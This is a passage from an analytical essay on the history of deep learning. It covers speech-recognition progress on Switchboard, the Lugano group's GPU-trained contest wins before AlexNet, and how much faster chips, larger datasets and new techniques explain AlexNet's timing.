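The equal-data comparison was a better guide to later results, because researchers could later add the same refinements to the networks. If the networks had kept their one-third advantage over the 17.1% system, they would have reached about 11.7%. By 2015, according to Saon and colleagues, several groups could easily reach 12% to 14% with much simpler systems than those of 2004, and IBM had already reached 10.4% with only 262 hours of training calls.

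This choice of baseline didn't matter for ImageNet because the contest supplied the training images, so the best old system was also the best one trained on the same data. AlexNet's error was 36% below the previous year's best. A Switchboard contest that limited entrants to the same 309 hours of calls and banned speaker adaptation might have produced a similar upset in 2011.

Specialists also ranked the advance differently. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called it "arguably the largest gain" from a single technology in speech recognition, citing a reduction of more than 40% compared with a conventional mixture model. Hinton and colleagues had ranked first a training method for hidden Markov models introduced almost forty years earlier.

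### The slope up to "human parity"

The later scores show a clear change of pace. All the figures from 2011 onwards are for the Switchboard part of the 2000 test.

| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Microsoft, 309 hours | 16.1% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |

From 2011 to 2017 the error fell by about 16% a year. Starting from IBM's 15.2% instead of 16.1% gives nearly the same rate, so it matters little here which figure was the record in 2011. Progress was much faster than in the 2000s, but hardly faster than the 15% a year of the late 1990s. Extending a line through the 1995 and 2004 scores on a logarithmic scale gives 3.4% in 2017. Although the early tests used different recordings, the best reading is that deep networks ended a plateau and returned progress to its earlier pace. The ImageNet series was too short to show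 such a pattern.

Part of the decline came from methods other than neural networks. In the last stage of IBM's 2015 work, better language models, which estimate how likely words are to follow one another, cut the error from 9.3% to 8.0%. About 0.9 of those 1.3 points came before the team added a neural network to this part of the system, mostly from using more text and another kind of statistical model.

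The test also overstated the programs' accuracy, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data and, as Saon and colleagues point out, their models are very good at memorising voices. This probably does not explain the trend, because the error fell about as fast on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. IBM's 2017 system made 47% fewer errors on Switchboard and 46% fewer on CallHome than the system that preceded its 2015 one.

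Xiong, Droppo and colleagues claimed in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (October 2016) that Microsoft's program was as accurate as professional transcribers. For years researchers had cited a human error rate of 4%, which the team traced to a "personal communication". To get a more reliable figure, they added the test recordings to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a transcription company. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the transcript. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the program.

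IBM's team repeated the measurement with three transcribers chosen for the quality of their earlier work and a fourth who checked their transcripts. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, so IBM's new program, at 5.5% and 10.3%, had not reached parity on either. Microsoft had measured professionals doing routine work, while IBM measured the best of a careful group, and either can reasonably count as human performance. At the rate of progress in those years, the choice of standard moves the date of parity by less than a year on Switchboard but by about three years on CallHome.

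In 2012, programs still did not recognize speech as well as people. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) notes that people still recognized speech better in most settings, even though programs had passed the human error rates on the two most commonly studied speech benchmarks several years earlier.

### A method that spread in stages

Unlike the ImageNet contest of 2012, speech recognition offers results from several laboratories on several kinds of recording, but the laboratories did not discover the method independently. The Bing network was developed from one that had worked on TIMIT, and Microsoft applied the Bing recipe unchanged to Switchboard. Google also loosely based its network on a TIMIT design, and IBM's pretraining resembled the Bing version. The results are therefore better evidence that the method worked on new problems than that many groups were about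 to find it.

Deep networks spread through speech recognition in about three years, from the first TIMIT results in 2009 to the joint review in 2012. Lee and Lee (2011), in *Deep learning of speech features for improved phonetic recognition*, called the 23.0% result "remarkable" and proposed a simpler design. By the time AlexNet won, speech specialists had seen deep networks succeed on isolated sounds, then short voice queries, then long conversations.

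The speech results seem to have attracted little notice outside the field. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short essay built around charts of benchmark scores, dates the break to 2012 or 2013 and places the improvement in speech recognition after the one in object detection. But the Switchboard result came a year before AlexNet.

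## Earlier contest wins by GPU-trained networks

In image recognition, too, neural networks trained on GPUs were winning contests more than a year before AlexNet. One group at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, won most of them. The group consisted of Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jonathan Masci, Luca Maria Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has since claimed priority for much of what made AlexNet work. The group's record is also evidence about when a similar result would have come if the Toronto team had not entered the ImageNet challenge.

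### Faster training, 2006 to 2009

The first attempts to train networks on graphics chips (GPUs) brought modest gains. In *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms* (2006), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard ran a two-layer network more than three times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. In the same year, Simard, Kumar Chellapilla and Sidd Puri of Microsoft Research tried a convolutional network that read digits and Latin characters. Their paper, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, reports that a GPU made the network 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. Better-organised code on an ordinary processor made it 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, so the GPU was only about a third faster than that code. OpenGenus, a programming site that summarised the paper, gives test errors below 1.2%. Simard and two other colleagues had already reached a lower error of 0.40% on the same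 digits in 2003.

Programmers at that time had to write every calculation as a graphics operation. After Nvidia's software removed this requirement, several groups reported much larger speed-ups in 2009.

AlexNet's first author was among them. In April of that year, more than three years before AlexNet, Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, described a network for colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten categories. The collection, CIFAR-10, became a standard test. The convolutions, which took up 90% of the training time, ran 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU. The network had a single convolutional layer and trained in about 20 minutes. It labelled about 58% of the test pictures correctly, while the best of Krizhevsky's other methods managed about 65%.

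Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford trained networks on a GPU to find patterns in unlabeled patches of photographs (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009). The GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast as an ordinary processor, with the largest gains on the largest networks. It processed a million patches with a network of 45 million weights in 29 minutes, while the ordinary processor took more than a day. They also trained a network of about 100 million weights, while the comparable networks they found in the literature had fewer than 4 million. The experiments measured running time, so there is no error rate to compare with AlexNet's.

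Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, came closest to describing AlexNet in advance. Working at the University of Bonn, they sped up training about a hundredfold and wrote that this opened the way to training on large collections of high-resolution photographs. *CHAOS* (2017), a later paper on parallel training, reports what are probably the same program's results, a speed-up of up to 115 times and an error of 8.6% on NORB, a set of photographs of toys. In 2009, Behnke and another colleague, Rafael Uetz, reached an error of 2.87% on NORB with a different GPU program. This was the best published result at the time, so a GPU-trained network already held an image-recognition record.

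### Records from Lugano

The Lugano group began with a network that did not use convolution. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a network with six layers and 12 million weights on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Before each pass through the data, their program slightly rotated and stretched every training digit, and warped it to imitate the unsteady muscles of a writer's hand. The network hardly ever trained on the same image twice, so it could not simply memorise the answers. Training took almost five days on one GPU. The group measured a fortyfold speed-up over an ordinary processor, which would have needed about half a year.

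The network got 0.35% of the 10,000 test digits wrong, against a previous best of 0.39%. Chance could easily produce that difference of four digits. The network's training method mattered more than its score. Many researchers believed that deep networks needed pretraining without labels, which the Toronto speech networks used, but this one learned from labelled examples and backpropagation alone, as AlexNet later did.

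In January 2011 the group moved to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that ran 10 to 60 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. It matched the 0.35% error rate on MNIST and set records of 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10.

Neither record was a large advance. The previous best on NORB was Bonn's 2.87%, and the Lugano figure is an average over 100 training runs whose errors ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%. CIFAR-10 is more like ImageNet because it consists of ordinary photographs. On that test, the network reduced the previous best error of 20.40% by only 4% in relative terms. Most of its success there came from randomly shifting the training pictures by up to 5%, without which the error was almost 29%. An observer in early 2011 could reasonably have concluded that GPU-trained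 networks were competitive on small photographs but not far ahead.

### The contest list, checked against the organisers

Contest wins are stronger evidence than such records because someone other than the entrants scores the entries. Lists of the Lugano group's wins usually come from the group itself and include four from before AlexNet's win.

| Contest | Task | Lugano's score | Who confirms first place |
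|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese handwriting, 2011 | Identify single characters from images | 92.18% correct | An organiser |
| German traffic signs, 2011 | Sort photographs into 43 kinds of sign | 99.46% correct | The organisers |
| Neuron membranes, 2012 | Trace cell boundaries in microscope images | | The group |
| Cell division, 2012 | Find dividing cells in images of tissue | | The group |

The Chinese contest had four tasks, and the confirmed win is in one of them, recognising single characters in scanned images. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition*, give 92.18% as the best score on this task. Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016), one of whom organised the contest, confirm that Lugano's convolutional network came first. They add that every entry to the previous contest, in 2010, used traditional methods, and that deep learning gradually took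 over afterwards. This small field therefore began to change a year before the ImageNet challenge did.

The traffic-sign contest had two stages. GTSRB's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*, the organisers' table for January 2011, shows Lugano leading with 98.98% correct. Pierre Sermanet, who worked with LeCun at New York University, scored 98.97%. People scored 98.81%, and the best support vector machine with hand-designed features scored 97.88%. Judging by their names, Lugano's leading entries also used hand-designed features, alongside a convolutional network. Lugano's best purely convolutional entry scored 98.46%, below both LeCun's group and the human volunteers.

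By the final in San Jose that August, the Lugano group had switched to a committee, which combines the outputs of several separately trained networks. The group had already used one in March to cut the MNIST error to 0.31%, as reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). Its traffic-sign committee had 25 convolutional networks and used no hand-designed features. For the final set of images, GTSRB's *Results* lists the committee at 99.46% correct, people at 98.84%, Sermanet and LeCun at 98.31%, and the best non-neural program from the contest at 96.14%.

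Schmidhuber's own history, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), gives the Lugano error as 0.56%, but the organisers' table implies 0.54%. The table is also open to results from after the contest, which may explain the difference. He describes the committee as the first system to recognise visual patterns better than people in a controlled competition. The results of the final support this, but LeCun's group had also passed the human score in the first stage, in the same three days in January as Lugano.

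The traffic-sign win was proportionally larger than AlexNet's. Lugano's error in the final was 86% below that of the best non-neural program, but this overstates the network's advantage because the strongest support vector machine from January is missing from the final table. In the January stage, the reduction was 52%. AlexNet's error was 37% below the runner-up's. In percentage points, AlexNet's lead was larger, at 9.8 compared with 3.3 for Lugano in the final. Older methods already did well on traffic signs, so there was much less room for a large percentage-point lead.

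The two biomedical entries in the table deserve somewhat less weight because they are not supported by an organiser's account. If accurate, they add variety to the record, since both tasks require a program to locate something in an image as well as recognise it. The traffic sign results are still the most important evidence for AlexNet, because they involved photographs of real objects in varying light.

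### What AlexNet shared and what it added

AlexNet and the Lugano networks had the same basic design. They stacked several convolutional layers and used max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region of a layer's output, so that a feature's exact position matters less. They learned from labelled images by backpropagation on GPUs, without pretraining.

This similarity does not show that Toronto took the design from Lugano. Krizhevsky had written his own GPU code 21 months before Lugano's convolutional program appeared. He adopted max-pooling later, since his 2009 network averaged neighbouring responses instead of keeping the strongest. But he could have got the idea from sources other than Lugano. Cireşan and colleagues credit a 2010 study from Bonn with showing the advantages of max-pooling, and Schmidhuber's history traces the idea to 1992. LeCun had trained convolutional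 networks by backpropagation long before either group.

AlexNet's main novelty was its scale. It sorted images into 1,000 categories, and each image was 224 pixels on a side, with 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. Most aspects of this scale had separate precedents. Chinese handwriting recognition involved thousands of categories, and in 2009 the Stanford group had trained a network with more weights than AlexNet's 60 million. AlexNet combined large photographs, many categories and a very large network in one system that learned from labels.

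A rough calculation suggests that scaling these networks to ImageNet took considerable engineering. Lugano's best CIFAR-10 network needed 532 seconds for one pass through 50,000 training pictures. ImageNet's training set had 24 times as many pictures, so with 49 times as many pixels in each, the same design would have needed about a week per pass on one GPU. AlexNet completed many passes in about a week on two GPUs. The Lugano group would have had to shrink the photographs, speed up the code or design a network that needed less computation. Its program already let filters skip pixels, which greatly reduces computation, so the group could probably have solved the problem with the tools it had.

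AlexNet also added techniques, most famously dropout. Schmidhuber argues that such techniques were not needed to win, because his group had won its contests without them. The Lugano digit network supports his argument. It had 200 weights for every original training image, compared with about 50 for AlexNet, yet it did very well on new digits without dropout.

However, that network relied on distorted copies of its training images, which help less with photographs. Cireşan and colleagues found that rotating, stretching and warping the pictures seemed to worsen results on NORB, because a toy seen from a new angle is not just a bent version of the same picture. Small shifts did help, on both NORB and CIFAR-10. Dropout also kept large networks from memorising their training images, and it did not require knowing which distortions were harmless. None of the Lugano contests combined ImageNet's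 variety of everyday objects with photographs as large as ImageNet's, so those wins cannot show what a network without dropout would have scored on ImageNet.

Schmidhuber's claim is more plausible if it concerns only first place. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, so AlexNet could have made 50% more mistakes and still won. Suppose its error without the added techniques had been a hypothetical 22%. It would have won by 4.2 points, but its lead over the earlier trend, on the plain percentage scale, would have shrunk from 2.9 years to 0.6. People who cite 2012 as a leap mean the size of the margin, and the Lugano record does not establish that AlexNet could have won by that much without the added techniques.

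### If the Toronto team had not entered

Without AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet contest would have shown no progress, because the best remaining score was slightly worse than the 2011 winning score. If a group had then entered a deep network in the next contest, the network could have won with any error below about 26%.

The Lugano group was probably the best prepared. By January 2011 it had fast, flexible code for convolutional networks and a computer with four graphics cards, twice as many as AlexNet used. Its February 2012 paper, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, claimed large improvements on the records for six image collections, including CIFAR-10. ImageNet's training photographs had been available since 2010, but the group did not enter the challenge in 2011 or 2012. This shows that a group with the means to produce a result may not produce it soon.

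LeCun's New York group had the longest experience with convolutional networks and had matched the Lugano group in the first traffic-sign stage. LeCun also knew early that GPUs were useful. Krizhevsky wrote in his 2009 paper that he had heard from LeCun about students at the University of California, Irvine, who claimed a hundredfold speed-up. But in the traffic-sign final, the New York group's network made three times as many errors as Lugano's, which makes the group slightly less likely to have won by a wide margin.

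Google was working on large photographs at the same time as the Toronto team, but with a different method. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* explains that researchers who wanted larger networks could either spread the work over many machines or use GPUs. Google used many machines for a project led by Quoc Le. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a nine-layer network with a billion connections that learned from 10 million unlabelled images, each 200 pixels on a side. Training took three days on 16,000 processor cores. The team then used labels to train the network on the larger ImageNet collection, which had roughly 20,000 categories. It classified 15.8% of the images correctly, 70% better than the previous best.

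That result came out months before AlexNet's and covered an even broader range of objects. It isn't comparable with a top-5 error on 1,000 categories, so it can't be used to infer how Google would have placed in the challenge. Still, a second team had achieved a large gain on ImageNet photographs with a deep network in the same year. Andrew Ng worked on both this project and the 2009 Stanford study, which links it directly to the earlier GPU work.

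With several groups this close, a comparable ImageNet result would most likely have come in the 2013 or 2014 contest, a delay of one or two years. Nine teams beat AlexNet's score in 2013, which also supports this estimate because it shows that many laboratories could do the engineering once they knew it was worth doing. But those teams had AlexNet to learn from, so their results are weak evidence of how long they would have taken to try the approach unprompted. A delay of three or four years is harder to believe, given how quickly deep networks were spreading in speech recognition, although nothing in the record rules it out.

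Even a short delay would have changed the apparent size of the jump. If another team had reached 16.4% in 2013, the result would have been 1.9 years ahead of the trend on the plain scale, because two years would have passed since the 2011 record instead of one. If the trend also included the poor 2012 scores, the earlier pace would fall to one point a year and the jump would grow to 8.8 years.

These estimates assume that the Toronto team only stayed out of one contest. The absence of the whole laboratory would have mattered more, because its work had influenced the other candidates. Krizhevsky assembled CIFAR-10, on which the Lugano group tested its networks. Hinton's group had helped revive interest in deep networks, started the run of successes in speech and urged other researchers to buy GPUs. The other groups' contest records are not enough to estimate how much longer they would have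 needed without these influences.

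## How much faster chips and larger datasets explain the timing

Several groups were close to a result like AlexNet's at the same time, which suggests a common cause. The usual explanation is that the method had existed for decades and succeeded once researchers had cheap GPUs and a million labelled images. AlexNet's team gave this explanation in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, writing that the deep networks of the 1980s had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

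AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 network. His 1989 network for handwritten digits was smaller still, with fewer than 10,000 weights, and learned from 7,291 grey images of 16 by 16 pixels. AlexNet's training set had about 165 times as many images, all larger and in colour, so it contained roughly 100,000 times as much pixel data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By a rough count, the 1989 network needed about 6 × 10¹⁰, one seven-millionth as many. Yet AlexNet took only about twice as long to train, five to six days compared with three for the 1989 network.

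### Chips for gamers and paid labels

Nvidia introduced CUDA, its software for using GPUs outside graphics, in 2006. A programmer writes a short program, and the chip runs many copies of it at once on different pieces of the data. According to Understanding AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and did not have neural networks in mind. Investors disliked the expense. Nvidia's share price fell by 70% by the end of 2008, a year in which most shares fell. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

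Nvidia could withstand a slow start because gamers already bought its chips. Earlier makers of neural network hardware had no such customers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes promising designs from the 1990s that soon disappeared because every new version required custom silicon and no consumer market covered the cost.

Labelled images became affordable through a different market, the one for online labour. Li's previous collection, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images, which she had checked herself over a few months. At that pace, one person would have needed centuries for ImageNet. Li took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, a large database of English words, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to check candidate photographs. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images she kept, for at least 42 million judgments in total. In the early 1990s, even a laboratory with a big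 enough supercomputer would have lacked the images to train a network like AlexNet.

Faster chips and larger datasets can explain why nobody produced AlexNet's result in 2000, but not why it came in 2012 rather than 2010 or 2011. The contest's training images were available from 2010, and Nvidia had sold the GTX 580, the card AlexNet's team used, since late 2010. Assuming GPU speeds doubled every two years, two cards from 2008 would have needed about 11 days for the same training. Older cards also had less memory, so the team would have had to use a smaller network, but this would have reduced accuracy only slightly. When the team trained a version on a single card with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, its top-5 error was only 1.2 percentage points higher.

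Nor did the images favour one team, since the winners of 2010 and 2011 had just as many and gained much less from them.

### Years of hardware progress in one purchase

An overhang is a resource that is already available but not yet used for a task it would greatly improve. GPUs became an overhang for neural networks because they had been getting faster for years while most researchers trained on ordinary processors.

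Suppose that ordinary processors double in speed every two years and that a GPU bought in 2010 trains networks 32 times as fast. Both figures are assumed. Thirty-two is five doublings, so the buyer gets a speed in 2010 that ordinary processors would reach only in 2020. In general:

years gained = log₂(speed-up) × doubling time

The table applies this formula to speed-ups that researchers measured at the time, assuming two different doubling times. One of them, two years, is the pace that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses for Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

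| Speed-up from switching to a GPU | Years gained if speeds double every 18 months (assumed) | Years gained if speeds double every 2 years (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Microsoft, 2006) | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 times (Lugano, 2011, low end) | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 60 times (Lugano, 2011, high end) | 8.9 | 11.8 |

Figures comparing GPUs with ordinary processors tend to overstate the hardware's share of the gain, because a slow program on the ordinary processor makes the GPU look better. Microsoft's GPU gained less than one year over well-organised code on an ordinary processor. Still, by 2011 the overhang was probably worth several years.

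According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 CPU cores for its 2012 network, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. GPUs were not strictly necessary, since a rich company like Google could reach a large scale without them, but few universities could.

Researchers used up this overhang in stages, first in speech recognition and then in recognizing handwritten digits and traffic signs. In the ImageNet challenge, the whole gain appeared at once because no earlier winner had used a GPU-trained network.

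An overhang of this kind produces a jump but no kink. In the first example, switching to GPUs puts the owner ten years ahead, but if GPUs also double in speed every two years, the owner's progress after the switch is no faster than before. ImageNet errors fell faster for several years after 2012 than they had before, so something else must have kept improving, such as the number of GPUs per network, the number of researchers or the methods themselves.

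### The 1989 network with later methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to separate the effects of better methods and more data by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used as many as the original had for training (7,291) and testing (2,007). His copy got 82 test digits wrong, close to the original's 102 errors on its own test set.

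Karpathy then added later methods without changing the size of the network or the number of training images. A different measure of error during training and a newer rule for adjusting the weights reduced the mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel reduced the mistakes to 43. Dropout and rectified units reduced the total to 32. A rectified unit is a neuron that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one unchanged. In separate runs, he increased the training set to 50,000 digits.

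| Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Later methods | 32 | 24 |

Together, the two changes removed 58 mistakes, but their shares depend on which comes first. If the methods come first, they remove 50 mistakes and the data only 8. If the data come first, they remove 28 and the methods 30. One solution is to average over both orders, which credits the methods with 40 mistakes (69%) and the data with 18 (31%). This average is called a Shapley value, a term from game theory.

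Training took more computation with both the later methods and the larger dataset. Karpathy reports that the later methods nearly quadrupled the training time, which in 1989 would have meant almost twelve days instead of three. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless cite the experiment as a gain from methods without extra computation. Some of the apparent effect of more data also came from extra computation. The run with the old methods and more data made 100 passes through the larger set instead of 23 through the smaller one. It therefore processed about 30 times as many images, which would have taken three months in 1989.

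The experiment suggests that some of the obstacles in 1989 were gaps in knowledge. Shifting the images produced the largest single gain, and it needed no new hardware or labels. But the experiment provides little evidence of how much each cause contributed in 2012. Karpathy kept the network small, so he did not test what GPUs made possible, and recognizing ten kinds of digit is far easier than recognizing 1,000 kinds of object. The improved rule he used for adjusting weights was also developed after AlexNet.

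### Dividing up the progress after AlexNet

Erdil and Besiroglu studied ImageNet itself. They extended an existing collection of results on 124 image-recognition models and estimated how many operations each had used in training, its compute. Then they fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy = s(C) × s(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images ÷ 1.28 million)

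Accuracy here is the share of images a program labels correctly with a single guess. The function s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to its actual accuracy. The terms that include the year represent better algorithms, because they raise the predicted accuracy of a later model that uses the same compute and images.

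Erdil and Besiroglu divided the improvement from one model to another among year, compute and data. They changed these one at a time in every possible order and averaged the results, as in the digit example. The table shows three of their comparisons. ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 are convolutional networks that came after AlexNet, and ViT-H/14 and BiT-L are larger models trained on more images.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
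|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | same data |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Across all their comparisons, algorithms account for 25% to 70% of the improvement and compute for about 30% to 55%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a similar study of programs that process text, gives the range for data as 10% to 30%. The first row matters most for the kink because ResNet won the 2015 contest. In the years when errors fell fastest, better algorithms seem to have contributed more than extra compute.

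Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a wide 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They also assume a constant pace, so their estimate cannot show whether algorithms improved in jumps.

The study reveals even less about 2012. It starts with AlexNet, so it does not compare AlexNet with the hand-designed methods that AlexNet beat. Extending the formula backwards gives absurd results. It predicts that accuracy would fall only from 61% to 58% if AlexNet were trained on 9,000 images, the size of Caltech 101, with everything else unchanged. That is nine images for each of 1,000 categories, too few for any network of the time to have learned them. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range of their data.

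Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 later models and found that better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 44-fold by 2019. AlexNet took about 11 days of GPU time to train, counting both cards. On a single ordinary processor 60 times slower than one of those GPUs, training would have taken almost two years, or about 15 days with the methods of 2019. Someone who knew those methods in 2012 could have matched AlexNet without a GPU. But researchers needed fast hardware to discover them, because each experiment would have taken so long on an ordinary processor.

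### Gains that depend on scale

Percentages like these are most useful if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on language models, programs that learn to predict text. They removed individual techniques from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most techniques saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the actual gain from all the techniques together was 7.9-fold.

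They then compared the LSTM with the transformer, which began to replace it in 2017, at several sizes. The transformer needed about one eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach an easy target, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale, and they estimate that it was 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023 models, and they attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. For small models, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. Their largest transformer had 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures depend on a long extrapolation.

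If image recognition works the same way, nobody can divide the credit for AlexNet neatly between its method and its inputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that faster computers alone would have lowered the error of the old methods by 2 points, neural networks on old computers would have lowered it by 1, and the two together lowered it by 9. Six of those points come only from the combination, so any way of dividing them is arbitrary. In the digit experiment, by contrast, each change achieved less once the other was in place.

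The image results before 2012 fit the idea that networks gained more from scale than other methods did. In early 2011, Lugano's network reduced the best error on CIFAR-10's 50,000 tiny training pictures by 4%, while AlexNet reduced the best ImageNet error by 36%, but the two networks also differed in design. AlexNet's team ran a closer comparison on a larger version of ImageNet, with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories, half of the images for training. AlexNet's top-5 error there was 40.9%, which was 33% lower than the best earlier method's 60.9%. The reduction on the 2010 contest images was 34%, so the advantage did not grow with the larger dataset. That dataset had fewer training images per category, which may have hidden an effect of scale.

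### Cheaper computation, or the right kind

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, makes the best-known general argument about computation. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back. He thinks general methods that can use more computation do better in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. His examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the same thing happened about twenty years later.

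Speech recognition has followed this pattern twice. In a 1970s contest, statistical programs based on hidden Markov models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep networks later used even more computation and even less human knowledge. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT.

The contrast is less clear in AlexNet's case than this summary suggests. Its rivals also learned from over a million labelled images, although only in their last step, and AlexNet itself contained human knowledge about pictures. Its team wrote that a network for this task needs "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for missing data. They chose a convolutional network because its design reflects the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. Sutton acknowledges that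 modern networks keep convolution and a few similar assumptions, so his lesson is a matter of degree. A reader who accepted it in 2005 would have expected learned features to win eventually, but could not have used it to predict that this would happen in 2012.

*Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. The study supports his account of the field's direction more strongly than his explanation for it, because researchers could have moved towards general methods for several reasons, including AlexNet's success.

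Hooker agrees that computation was decisive but argues that the type of hardware mattered as well as the price of computation. In her terms, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available machines, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well but are slow to move large amounts of data to and from memory. This slows the training of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. She therefore blames unsuitable hardware for much of the three-decade delay before researchers widely accepted deep networks.

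Karpathy's experiment supports part of this argument. His laptop's ordinary processor trained the 1989 network in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation, while a powerful modern GPU was slower than the laptop. The network was too small, and processed too few images at once, to use the GPU's full capacity. A GPU's advantage therefore depended on the size of the network, and a researcher who tried an early GPU on a small one could easily have concluded that switching was not worthwhile.

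Suitable chips in 1995 would not have given anyone a million labelled photographs, so hardware explains less of the delay in image recognition than Hooker's account implies. She also admits that it is hard to establish whether a different method would have won on different machines. Her best example, capsule networks, is more recent. This design, meant to cope better with rotated objects, runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her idea to AlexNet and describes both faster progress for methods that suit GPUs and possible delays for those that do not.

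### The case for new techniques

Some of AlexNet's success came from techniques that LeCun's early networks lacked. Its team lists rectified units as the most important feature of the design. Older networks used neurons whose output levels off for large inputs, which slows training. On CIFAR-10, a small network with rectified units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the older kind. If chip speed doubles every two years, a sixfold speed-up equals about five years of progress in chips. The advantage varies between networks, but the team says they could not have experimented with such large ones without rectified units.

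Initialisation, the choice of starting values before training, mattered less. Every neuron adds a constant to its weighted sum, and the team started this constant at 1 in most layers. A rectified unit that receives only negative inputs outputs zero and learns nothing, so the positive constant helped early training.

Even ImageNet was too small by itself for a network of this size, and dropout helped make up for the shortage of data. Choosing one label out of 1,000 gives about 10 bits of information, so the labels of 1.2 million images supply about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. With so little information per weight, the network could have memorised its training images. The team reports "substantial overfitting" without dropout but gives no error rate for that case. It also trained the network on random crops and mirror images, and reports that without them it would have had to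 use much smaller networks.

The AlexNet paper gives figures for several smaller refinements. Adjusting each neuron's output to the activity of its neighbours lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and letting the pooling regions overlap lowered it by 0.3. Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image cut the error by 1.3 points, and averaging five networks cut it by 1.8. If these effects add up, AlexNet would have had an error of about 21% without them, low enough to win but only about one year ahead of the earlier trend on the plain percentage scale.

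The main techniques appeared closer to the 2012 breakthrough than CUDA or ImageNet did. Vinod Nair and Hinton described rectified units in 2010, and Hinton's group published dropout in July 2012, a month after the contest released its training images. AlexNet may not have needed either technique to win, since Lugano's networks did not use dropout. But both papers came from Hinton's laboratory, so another team with the same GPUs and photographs might have needed more time to win by a similar margin.

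## What researchers wrote and predicted before the results

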